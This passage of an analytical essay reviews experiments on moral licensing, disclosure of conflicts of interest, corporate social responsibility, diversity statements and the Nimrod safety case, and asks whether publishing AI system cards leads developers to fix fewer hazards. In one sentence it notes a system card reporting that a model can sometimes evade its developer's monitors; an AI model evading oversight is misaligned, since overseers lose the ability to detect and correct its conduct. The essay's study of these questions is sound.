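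This idea is looser than the licensing that Monin and Miller studied, in which people have first done something good. An adviser who copies out a sentence that the experimenter dictated has done nothing especially good. The adviser's excuse is that the listener now knows about the problem, so some of the responsibility seems to have passed to the listener. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) call both ideas moral licensing in *The Limits of Transparency*. These experiments can therefore show that people who disclose behave worse without showing that anyone has built up moral credits. For a system card, the excuse "they were warned" is closer to the belief that a warned user carries the risk. That belief is also a cause of substitution, but a different one from licensing.

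The other explanation is strategic exaggeration, which requires no guilt. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice inflates it to compensate. Suppose the estimator's guess is a weighted average:

guess = *w* × suggestion + (1 − *w*) × own impression.

If the estimator's own impression is $16 and the adviser wants a guess of $20, the adviser has to suggest 16 + 4/*w* dollars, where *w* is the weight the estimator gives the suggestion. That is $21 with a trusting estimator (*w* = 0.8) and $24 if disclosure lowers *w* to 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how an adviser could become less truthful while aiming for the same guess.

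Loewenstein and colleagues concede that this may not be very logical, because an adviser with no scruples would have exaggerated as far as possible from the start. Something must make the adviser stop at $20, perhaps conscience, fear of seeming ridiculous, or the pay schedule, which in the coin-jar study offered nothing extra for a guess more than about $5 too high.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations, strategic exaggeration and moral licensing, in separate studies. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, which fits the strategic explanation. A smaller group toned their advice down because they expected a warned listener to dismiss anything obviously inflated. In the licensing study, participants rated intentionally misleading advice as less unethical when a disclosure came first. Loewenstein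 and colleagues consider this strong evidence for licensing. The ratings show that people accept disclosure as an excuse, but not how far they would act on it, and the same adviser could have both motives.

The excuse would matter less if people could protect themselves once warned, but often they can't. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice with different prizes. In a pilot test, about 92% of people preferred the better die. When advisers with a hidden conflict of interest recommended the worse one, 52% of people took it. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, even though they trusted the advice less. They felt that refusing would amount to accusing the adviser of corruption, or would deny the adviser a reward they both now knew about. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict privately.

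A second, unbiased opinion also helped people discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest, but only under nearly ideal conditions. People had to receive both opinions together, each correctly labeled, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased.

### How well has the result held up?

Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study in 2019 and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, records the replication as successful. Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed advice recipients' estimates, but the two studies combined showed that disclosure left recipients with less money.

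The first experiment in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found the same result with a different task. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that exactly 409 were filled in. Their partners had to guess that number after seeing only nine of the dots. A partner earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the right number, while the adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when their conflict of interest was hidden and by 92 when they had to disclose it, an effect size of about 0.66.

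Chen and Richardson (2019), in *Conflict of Interest, Disclosure and Vertical Relationships*, got a different result. Their participants played a financial adviser who recommended one of two assets to a client and suggested a price. The conflict of interest made advisers more likely to recommend the asset that paid them more, but disclosing it had little influence. In a shorter 2017 article on the same project, they reported no moral licensing or strategic exaggeration, and advisers lost money from disclosure but clients did not. However, each group had fewer than 30 advisers, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect.

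The clearest positive results all come from a small group of collaborators (Sah has published on this subject with both Cain and Loewenstein). Other researchers have had more mixed results, which is a reason for some caution. But their results don't show that the positive ones are wrong, because they also changed the design, often on purpose, to see what would make disclosure work.

### When disclosure improved conduct

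It isn't obvious in advance which way disclosure should push people. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, set the problem out with a model from the economists Steven Levitt and John List. Simplified, a person's satisfaction from a dishonest act is

*U* = *M*(*n*, *s*) + *W*,

where *W* is the money gained and *M* is a moral cost, a negative number that depends on the prevailing norm *n* and on the scrutiny *s* that the act will receive. Disclosure increases scrutiny, which makes dishonesty more costly. It may also change the norm, so that misleading a warned person seems less wrong. If dishonesty can also cost the adviser future business, disclosure affects *W* too. The experiments that found benefits mostly strengthened one of the forces on the side of honesty.

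Church and Kuang added punishment in an experiment that paired 202 students, one as adviser and one as investor, for a single round. The investor predicted a number between 1 and 100 and could bet on the prediction. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50 and, if the investor bet, earned more the higher the prediction was. In some sessions, investors could pay to fine advisers whose advice was more than 10 away from the true number. Bias, measured as the distance between the advice and 38 (the middle of the adviser's range), averaged 20 without disclosure, whether or not fines were possible. With disclosure, it averaged 15 when fines were not possible and 10 when they were.

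Church and Kuang conclude that disclosure works together with sanctions. The group with both differed significantly from the other three combined. But with about 25 advisers in each group, the drop from 15 to 10 is too small to show that fines added anything to disclosure. Disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, although it had in the coin-jar study. Church and Kuang attribute this to the investors' freedom to refuse the bet. Without fines, 22% of investors refused after learning of the conflict, compared with none when it was hidden, and an adviser whose investor didn't bet lost the bonus.

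When Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010) let advisers build reputations and gave their clients feedback on the true values over repeated rounds, disclosure reduced bias.

In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), Sah found that the effect of disclosure on bias varied with the norms of the adviser's role. When ordinary participants played the adviser, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they expected advisers to look after themselves, and to reduce it in medical advice, where they expected patients to come first. Among real financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically reduced bias. Sah argues that disclosure reminds people of whatever norm they already associate with the role. Safety staff presumably have professional norms of their own, which suggests that results from students may exaggerate the danger.

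The other two experiments by Sah and Loewenstein are the most useful for the question of hazards, because advisers could avoid the conflict of interest altogether. Before giving advice about the dots, they chose between earning $5 if their partner guessed accurately and earning $10 if the partner guessed at least 100 too high, which created the conflict. In one experiment, 63% of advisers chose the conflict when nobody would know, and 33% when they would have to disclose it. In the other, which recruited 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% chose it without disclosure, 24% when disclosure was voluntary, and 16% when it was mandatory.

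Bad advice became rarer as a result. With mandatory disclosure, the share of advisers who overstated the number by at least 100 fell from 27% to 8% in the first experiment and from 30% to 10% in the second. Most of those who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons. Turning it down cost them money in the first experiment, where they earned $1.79 on average and those who took the conflict earned $3.33.

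Disclosure also made little difference to how much the remaining conflicted advisers exaggerated. In the alumni experiment, they overstated the number of dots by 146 with mandatory disclosure and by 144 without it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that licensing requires people to see themselves as honest in a situation they couldn't avoid, and that choosing the conflict removes that excuse. However, the groups were small, and disclosure had changed who was in them.

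Voluntary disclosure comes closest to a good deed in Monin and Miller's sense. Of the 20 alumni who accepted the conflict of interest when disclosure was voluntary, 11 disclosed it. They overstated the number of dots by 118 on average, compared with 159 for the nine who did not disclose. If disclosure had licensed exaggeration, those who disclosed should have overstated more. But more honest people may have been more likely to disclose, and 20 people are too few to tell.

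### Was lying too easy to detect?

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reject most of the favourable results as unrealistic. Advisers in the coin-jar and house-price studies had plausible deniability, because neither the estimator nor the researchers could prove that someone who valued a jar at $24 didn't believe it. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a very narrow range. Many gave advice outside it, and the feedback then exposed them as liars. Cain and Banker think it unsurprising that disclosure helps there. A patient who learns that her doctor might be biased is in a different position from one who has just caught her doctor lying.

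Cain and Banker make the same objection to Church and Kuang's experiment, in which bad advisers were always fined if an investor requested it. Church and Kuang had conceded this point. In some of Sah's designs, medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, while financial advisers had more room for doubt, so either the medical setting or the lack of deniability could have reduced the bias. Cain and Banker argue that when Sah removed deniability from both settings, the experiment showed only that medical norms reduce deliberate lying. They think most doctors with conflicts of interest sincerely come to believe that the profitable treatment is also the best one, rather than lie about it.

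Cain has a stake in this dispute as an author of the original findings, but the objection is a good one where it applies, though it doesn't explain every result. Church and Kuang found that disclosure didn't increase bias even in the sessions where advisers faced no fines. The freedom to walk away explains that better than the ease of catching liars. In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, advisers knew the exact number of dots, so anyone who overstated it knew the advice was false, yet disclosure still made their advice worse. Their partners couldn't check the number during the experiment. This suggests that whether other people can find out matters more than whether advisers can deceive themselves.

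Deck and Tracy ran the experiment needed to address the dispute, combining reputations with plausible deniability. Seventy-two people took part over 29 rounds. Advisers estimated the value of two jars of coins, and clients chose an adviser and then a jar. An adviser earned 75 cents for each client who chose them and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. Clients rated their advisers from one to five stars, and an extra star made an adviser about 32 percentage points more likely to get the next client, so advisers had a reputation to protect.

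Without disclosure, advisers valued the same jar about equally whether or not it carried the bonus, but with disclosure they valued it 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus. Clients gave nearly the same average ratings in both groups (3.4 and 3.5 stars), which suggests that they didn't notice a bias this small on jars worth about $18. This fits both Cain and Banker's argument and the reputation theory of licensing, because a bias that clients miss doesn't harm an adviser's reputation.

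The evidence is weak, however. Each group had only 18 advisers, and after accounting for the many estimates each adviser made, Deck and Tracy put the chance of seeing a tilt this large if there were no real effect at about 10%.

### How far the comparison with system cards goes

A developer often has plausible deniability, because when a system card describes the remaining risk as acceptable, readers usually can't tell whether the launch date influenced that judgement. The people who made the judgement may not know either. In that respect, the developer's situation is more like the coin-jar study than Church and Kuang's experiment. The resemblance is weaker for hazards that outsiders can reproduce. If a card describes a safeguard as reliable and a customer quickly breaks it, the developer is more like Koch and Schmidt's advisers, whose clients learned the true value at the end of the round.

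Developers also warn their audience when they publish safety documentation. Customers and regulators can read about the hazard, so a team can tell itself that those readers accepted it knowingly.

An adviser discloses an incentive, which helps the client decide how much to trust the advice, whereas a system card discloses a hazard to readers who already know that the developer makes money from releasing models. Strategic exaggeration therefore applies only to part of the system card. A developer that expects sceptical readers might describe its safeguards too confidently, but this would not directly change how many hazards it fixes. Only the excuse that people were warned could lead it to fix fewer.

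A hazard also differs from the conflict in the coin-jar study because a developer can often remove it before publishing, so Sah and Loewenstein's avoidable conflicts are a better comparison. If we treat keeping the conflict as shipping a hazard unfixed, their first experiment on avoidable conflicts gives *p*₀ = 0.63 and *p*₁ = 0.33, so *p*₁ − *p*₀ = −0.30. The alumni experiment, with mandatory disclosure, gives −0.23. Both results favour publication. But their advisers could remove the conflict by choosing the other pay scheme, at a cost of a dollar or two, whereas fixing a hazard can delay a launch by weeks, and some hazards have no known complete fix. Hazards without a known fix are closer to the unavoidable conflicts, where disclosure made advisers behave worse. By this analogy, publication would encourage developers to make the easy repairs but might make them less careful with the hazards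 they can't remove.

Cain and Banker also warn that reliance on disclosure may replace efforts to eliminate the conflicts themselves, a danger they call perhaps the most consequential. This substitution would happen at the level of policy, so it could occur even if no individual adviser felt licensed. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them.

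Many of the people whom a model could harm will never read its system card. In the experiments, the person who received the warning was also the person who would lose money. A developer can't honestly say that a fraud victim was warned by a system card she has never heard of, so the excuse of having warned people should be weaker for harms to outsiders. But developers may also be less careful about outsiders because they feel distant from them. Sah and Loewenstein cite earlier work of their own as evidence that advisers give more biased advice when they feel far removed from the people affected. Outsiders also lack the option of walking away that Church and Kuang's investors had, because they never chose to use the model.

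In the house-price study, the same adviser wrote out the disclosure and gave the advice. At an AI developer, the people who write about a hazard usually aren't the executives who approve the release. Licensing could therefore affect the decision only if the writers' candour made the executives less careful.

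## Can a company's good deed license the people who work there?

In most licensing experiments, the same person does the good deed and makes the later choice. AI developers usually split these roles between the specialists who write the system card and the executives who decide whether to release the model. The card could still make executives less careful if they treated their colleagues' candour as their own good deed, or as a good deed by the company for which every employee shares credit. Executives might also, like outsiders, take the card's openness as a sign that the company has its hazards under control. Studies of each possibility in other settings have had mixed results.

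### Borrowing someone else's good deed

Kouchaki (2011) reported five studies of "vicarious" moral licensing, in which one person's good deed licenses someone else. In one study, participants who learned that others from the same pool of volunteers had shortlisted a Latino applicant then rated him as less suitable for an ambitious job stereotypically associated with white workers. Kouchaki found that a group's good behaviour raised its members' opinion of their own morality, and that members with a higher opinion of their morality gave more prejudiced ratings. People who identified strongly with the group expressed more prejudice after learning of its good behaviour.

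*Taking Close Others' Environmental Behavior Into Account When Striking the Moral Balance?* (Meijers, Noordewier and colleagues, 2019) discusses that work and examines whether the two people have to be close. In the first study, 63 Americans imagined a partner or good friend buying a refrigerator. Participants reported weaker environmental intentions of their own when that person chose an energy-efficient model for the sake of the environment than when that person chose one to match the kitchen (4.5 against 5.2 on a seven-point scale).

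Their second study reused Sachdeva's imaginary factory. Students who had pictured a close friend sorting waste for recycling ran the pollution filters 58% of the time, compared with 67% for those who had pictured someone less close, such as a fellow student. Nobody pictured neutral behaviour, so the friend's good deed could have licensed less effort, or the less close person's could have encouraged more.

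In the fourth study, another person's good deed appeared to encourage participants rather than license them. Participants reported stronger environmental intentions when someone they weren't close to had sorted waste than when that person had put it all in the wrong bin. A close friend's behaviour made no significant difference. Meijers and colleagues found this pattern only after adjusting for how much participants saw themselves as environmentally friendly. The article's table also labels the averages differently from its text, and if the table is right, the close friend's behaviour made the difference. Across the studies that compared a close friend's good behaviour with neutral or bad behaviour, the pooled licensing effect was 0.43, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.83.

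Meijers et al. count coworkers among people who are not close. By their account, a system card written by one department should do little to license an executive in another, and might even encourage her to be careful. Kouchaki's volunteers were presumably not close to each other, yet they did license each other, so a shared group identity might substitute for closeness. Acierno tested this with political parties in an undergraduate thesis, *Can Good Groups Create Immoral Individuals?* (2020). Across three studies, Acierno found no strong evidence that people behave worse after learning of their party's good deeds, or that strong supporters are more susceptible.

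There is less evidence that a company's good deed can license its employees than there is for ordinary licensing, which has mostly failed to replicate. Whether one employee's good deed can license a colleague is an open question.

### When the company does the good deed

Companies can also do good, for example by giving to charity. Such voluntary efforts to benefit society are called corporate social responsibility (CSR). Two field experiments tested how CSR affects workers' honesty, and they reached opposite conclusions.

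For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 people for a real job and told only some of them about the firm's charitable giving. They reported that 24% more workers shirked their main duties when told about the giving. They attributed this to moral licensing, theorizing that working for a charitable firm feels like a good deed.

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, hired 697 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. The workers had to phone five numbers for an eyewear company and leave a voicemail if nobody answered. Some read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, while others read that customers got a second pair free. By design, half the workers also signed a pledge to report their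 calls honestly. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned all the numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they could compare workers' reports with the messages they actually left.

More than 60% of the workers lied at least once. Those at the charitable company falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, and the honesty pledge reduced false reports by 0.54. Combining the two added little. Neither the charity nor the pledge made workers less likely to invent survey answers to claim a 25-cent bonus, which is arguably a worse lie. The 0.65 figure comes from a model that adjusts for workers' characteristics. Without that adjustment the evidence was weaker, with about a 7% chance of seeing a gap as large as the one found if the charity made no difference.

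Burbano and Chiles object that List and Momeni's result depends on unusual wording. In the 2017 working paper, shirking rose significantly only when the firm said it was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Without those words, the main results were not significant. Burbano and Chiles argue that companies rarely describe their charity this way, and that the phrase was included to elicit licensing.

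The objection is a good reason not to generalise from List and Momeni to ordinary corporate charity. If it is right, though, workers may feel licensed when the good deed is partly theirs, which would if anything help the theory of licensing and make personal ownership of a system card important. But a significant result with the phrase and a non-significant one without it don't establish that the phrase mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that shirking rose by 24 points with the phrase and 15 without it, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first result would be significant, yet the difference between them would be 9 points with a standard error of 14, which could easily be due to chance. The working paper also described a larger experiment, with more than 3,000 workers and a 20% rise in shirking, so the objection may not apply in the same form to the published article.

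The phrase could also have annoyed workers. Those on low pay might have wondered why the firm was giving away money in their name instead of paying them more, and shirking out of annoyance is not licensing. *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well* (Cassar and Meier, 2018) makes the related argument that workers treat a firm's charity as a clue to what the firm is like, and that charity can backfire if they think the firm is using it to increase profits.

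Burbano and Chiles found some support for this in a survey of about 200 full-time employees, who imagined doing the same phone job. Among people who read about the donated glasses, those who agreed that the employer was doing good said they were less likely to lie about their calls, while those who didn't agree said they were more likely to. The donations didn't make people feel more strongly that they themselves were doing good by working there. The main result is shaky, however, because people rated the employer after saying whether they would lie, and anyone who had just said they probably would had a reason to think badly of the employer.

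This gives a way to distinguish licensing from cynicism at an AI developer. If staff become less careful because they believe in the system card, care should drop most among the most sincere believers. If the reason is that they think the card is marketing, care should drop most among the sceptics.

*Selfish Sharing?* (Berger and colleagues, 2020) was the only clear replication of licensing in the audit by Donnelly and colleagues, and the good actor in it was an organisation. The online experiment tested how honestly 746 taxpayers reported income from peer-to-peer platforms, which connect customers with people who provide services or share assets. Participants reported their income to the tax authority less honestly when the platform promoted its social benefits. The whole effect came from people with particular personal values, and a single success in the audit could be luck.

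The dishonesty in the tax experiment harmed an outsider, as an AI release could, whereas in both CSR experiments it harmed the employer. Burbano and Chiles think workers lied less because they felt they owed a good employer their honesty. At an AI developer, the same feeling might stop an engineer from hiding a bad test result from her managers. But it wouldn't necessarily make her argue for a delay that would cost the company money, and it could well discourage her from doing so.

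### Companies with good records

If licensing works at the level of the whole company, firms with a record of good deeds should later behave worse. *License to Ill* (Nealon, 2013), a University of California press release, describes a study by Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong that looked for this pattern in 49 firms from the 2002 Fortune 500. They found that firms with more responsible acts later committed more irresponsible ones, about one for every five responsible acts. The link was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

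The good deeds came before the misconduct, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that companies were making up for harm they had already done. But managers often anticipate trouble. A company that expects to close a factory or fight a lawsuit has a reason to build goodwill first, so the expected trouble could explain the good deeds. A chief executive who cares about looking moral might do more of this image-making.

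Size and publicity could also produce the pattern. Suppose a firm does 5 good acts and 1 bad one in a year, and a firm twice as large does 10 and 2. Across the two firms, every 5 extra good acts come with 1 extra bad one, without any licensing. Researchers can adjust for size more easily than for how closely people watch a company. A firm whose chief executive talks about morality probably attracts reporters who look for hypocrisy, so more of its misconduct gets reported. Ormiston and Wong chose firms whose chief executives had received a reasonable amount of press coverage, so their sample is weak evidence about companies with obscure ones.

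A correlation across 49 firms can show that good and bad conduct coexist, which matters to anyone who treats a long system card as proof of a safe company, but it can't show that the good conduct caused the bad. Comparing each firm with itself over time would remove the fixed differences between firms. An even better test would use an outside event that forced some firms to do good and left similar firms alone, such as a disclosure law that applied only to firms above a certain size.

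### When the audience grants the licence

A document can also weaken safety by reassuring people who would otherwise have complained, because the company then faces less pressure to fix anything. This can happen even if the document doesn't change how its authors feel.

*Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) tested this with "diversity structures", such as policies, training courses and awards that signal a company's commitment to treating women and minorities well. In six experiments, participants saw or thought about either a diversity structure or something neutral, such as a general mission statement, and then judged a company's fairness or a complaint of discrimination.

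| Participants | Diversity structure | What participants judged | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 243 white adults | Diversity statement | Whether the company was fair to minorities | 0.21 |
| 150 white adults | Diversity statement | Whether a black employee's claim was valid | 0.39 |
| 66 white men | Training on "women's success" | Whether they would side with women suing over hiring | 0.49 |
| 55 white men | Magazine award | Whether a real lawsuit by female employees was valid | 0.75 |
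| 53 white managers | Efforts at their own company | Whether a black employee's claim was valid | 0.79 |
| 39 white male students | Diversity statement and training | Whether the company discriminated against women | 0.92 |

In every experiment, the diversity structure made people more favourable to the company or less favourable to the complaint. In the experiment with 39 students, participants studied the records of ten men and ten women with equivalent qualifications on average. The women earned 81% as much as the men. Students who had read about diversity training remembered the pay gap at least as well as the others, but they were less likely to call it discrimination. Like Monin and Miller's credentials, the training changed how people interpreted the facts, but here the credentials belonged to the company, and observers interpreted the facts in its favour.

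The effect sizes rise steadily as the samples shrink, a pattern that publication bias tends to produce. The experiments also differed in who took part and what they judged, so bias isn't the only possible explanation. Still, the two largest samples probably give the more reliable estimates.

In the largest experiment, promotion records affected fairness ratings more than the diversity statement did. Kaiser and colleagues gave some participants records in which the company had promoted 28% of white employees and 10% of minority employees, and gave others records with equal rates. Fairness ratings averaged 3.9 with the unequal records and 5.3 with the equal ones. The diversity statement raised ratings by only 0.3, and its effect wasn't statistically significant among participants who saw the unequal records.

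Two later papers extended the finding. Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, in *It's fair for us*, found that diversity structures also made women less likely to see discrimination against women. Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015), in *Insidious procedures*, concluded that diversity awards make unfair personnel procedures look more legitimate. Both papers come from the same research group, so they don't show whether other researchers would find the effect.

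Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Edelman and colleagues (2011), cited by Kaiser and colleagues, reviewed more than 1,000 federal civil rights decisions spanning 35 years. They found that judges increasingly treated the existence of diversity structures as evidence that an employer was complying with the law, without asking whether the structures worked. Yet Kalev and colleagues (2006), who followed more than 700 organisations over 30 years, found that most diversity structures had no relation to later racial diversity among managers.

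Unlike a diversity statement, which doesn't disclose unequal promotions, a system card contains bad news. The card for GPT-6 Astra includes the finding that the model can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. The results with promotion records suggest that readers will respond to such findings if they can see them clearly. But few people read 200 pages closely, and those who know only that the card exists are in much the same position as Kaiser's participants who saw the statement but no records.

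Publication helps less if readers take the card's existence as a sign of safety and stop looking for problems. Scrutiny might then add fewer fixes than licensing removes. In that case, publication would leave more hazards unfixed, even though the developer's staff felt no more licensed than they would if readers kept looking.

### Which conditions matter inside an AI developer?

Personal ownership of the document should favour licensing, if the phrase in List and Momeni's experiment had the effect Burbano and Chiles think it did. The specialists who draft a system card have the strongest claim to it, but they have usually spent weeks working on it, which may favour consistency. If so, the people most at risk of licensing are those who get credit for the card without doing much of the work, such as an executive who approves it. At Anthropic, the chief executive approves the risk report and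 also decides on deployment, so one person can do the good deed and make the doubtful choice in close succession. Coworkers see both acts, and Rotella and colleagues found licensing only where other people were directly watching.

A shared safety mission could lead staff to act more responsibly or license them to take more risks. Kouchaki's results suggest that people who identify with a virtuous group feel licensed by it, but Acierno's don't. Burbano and Chiles found that workers behaved better at a company they thought was doing good. Their result is more relevant because it comes from real work, and it gives a mild reason to expect staff to act in line with the mission, at least in how honestly they report test results to each other. It is less clear that the mission would make them stricter about the release itself, because staff who believe their company is safer than its competitors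 may also believe that the world is better off if it launches first.

If Meijers and colleagues are right that people borrow good deeds mainly from those close to them, vicarious licensing is weaker when the people who decide on deployment are distant from those who wrote the safety documentation. But an executive who took no part in the testing knows the hazards mostly through documents, and may be reassured by how thorough they look. The nearest parallel is Kaiser's experiment, in which managers briefly listed what their own companies did for diversity or, in the control group, for environmental sustainability. They then read a black employee's complaint about lack of advancement and imagined that it had come up at their company. Those who had listed diversity efforts rated the complaint as less valid (3.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and less serious (4.5 against 5.5). Having different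 people write the documentation and decide on deployment therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent substitution.

In the same experiments, participants who had read a company's diversity statement tended to see the black employee who sued it as more of a complainer, and they liked him less. By analogy, an engineer who says a hazard needs fixing might get less sympathy if her company has just documented it at length, because her colleagues can point to the page where it appears.

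## When has safety paperwork replaced safety work, and when has disclosure reduced harm?

Aircraft makers, water utilities and mine owners documented hazards long before AI developers did, and the results are easier to observe. In several cases, people produced documents instead of fixing hazards, though not because the documents made them feel virtuous. In others, organisations that had to publish their failures later had fewer of them.

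### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In his executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the pipe in about 1969, connecting it to an extra air-conditioning system in about 1979 and installing permanent mid-air refuelling equipment in about 1989.

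The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the danger, because from 2002 its regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

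When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air pipe was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE had recommended only vague "further work". Its representatives gave the impression that the task was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately didn't disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team hadn't read them carefully and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. The ministry's team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed the pipe hazard as "tolerable".

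In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures.

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods could have corrected much of the safety case. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the official British guidance, lists some of the errors. The safety case relied on fire detection and suppression in a part of the aircraft that had neither. It said that the hot-air pipe was in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and by 2006 its operational aircraft had one a fortnight. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the safety case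 existed, and the only place to read all of it was one computer terminal at a BAE site.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the failure happened mainly because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew. He also blamed years of budget cuts and reorganisation, during which the ministry's logistics organisation had to reduce its costs by 20% in five years.

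A long record without a disaster is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a catastrophic fire. If the true rate were one fire per 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing none in 300,000 hours would be

*e*⁻³ ≈ 5%.

By the usual statistical standard, the record only just rules out a roughly one-in-ten chance of a fire every year. The Nimrods were also ageing and flying more demanding missions, so their early decades were even weaker evidence that they were safe in 2006.

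This account can be explained without moral licensing. People believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case existed, so the belief didn't depend on a feeling of having done good. BAE's staff were in a hurry and cut corners, and the ministry's team and QinetiQ each relied on work they hadn't checked. The document did have some effect of its own, because Haddon-Cave found that the handover lulled the ministry's team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. That effect is closer to the way diversity statements reassured outside observers than to people licensing themselves.

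The safety case probably did more harm by missing an existing risk than by creating a new one, since the same aircraft would have flown with the same pipe without it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. Better disclosure, at least between the organisations, would also have helped, because one slide showing that 40% of the hazards were still open would have made the sign-off much harder to justify.

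### The argument over safety cases

Britain relied heavily on safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, wanted operators to show themselves, as well as a regulator, that their activities were safe. The method then spread to other industries. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend such documents for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

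When Cullen later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, witnesses told him that railway companies hired consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors checked paperwork without checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave found the same faults in military aviation. He also complained that the documents gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that consultants sometimes padded them to justify their invoices.

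Safety documents can also come too late to change a design. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described the "apologetic safety case", which engineers write after they have finished the design. If they then discover a serious flaw, a redesign may be too expensive or politically unacceptable, so they assemble whatever evidence they can to argue that the flaw doesn't matter. Kelly's point applies to any document that a team writes shortly before a launch, including most of a system card.

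*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. An engineer asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will tend to collect successful tests, while one asked to find out how it could crash will look for fuel near hot pipes. Many safety cases are diagrams with the claim that the system is safe in the top box and supporting claims in the boxes below, which makes it easy to start from the conclusion. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote that researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

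Leveson also suggested that confirmation bias could spread to regulators, who may adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, objected in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers. He asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it too. Another post on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, makes a similar point. Some companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under both civil aviation rules and a safety-case regime, and its author had seen no systematic difference in how assessors approached them.

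These replies are reasonable objections to blaming safety cases in particular, but they don't show that the assessors are unbiased. If both regimes produced equally biased assessments, an experienced practitioner would see no difference between them. To test for bias directly, researchers could give two teams the same technical file, ask one to argue that the system is safe and the other that it isn't, and count how many planted hazards each team finds.

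Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth the cost. Haddon-Cave himself called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. He wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety at the outset.

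Nimrod is the best-documented example in this debate, but it is a single case, and investigators studied it because an aircraft had crashed. A safety case that prevented a crash, for example by leading a team to move a fuel pipe, would not prompt such an investigation. The critics have therefore shown how safety cases can fail, but not how often, or whether the alternatives fail less.

### Safety work and the safety of work

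Paperwork can also persist because it serves purposes other than preventing accidents. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. Filling in a risk assessment for a roofing job is safety work, whether or not it prevents a fall. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance and that preventing injuries is only part of its purpose.

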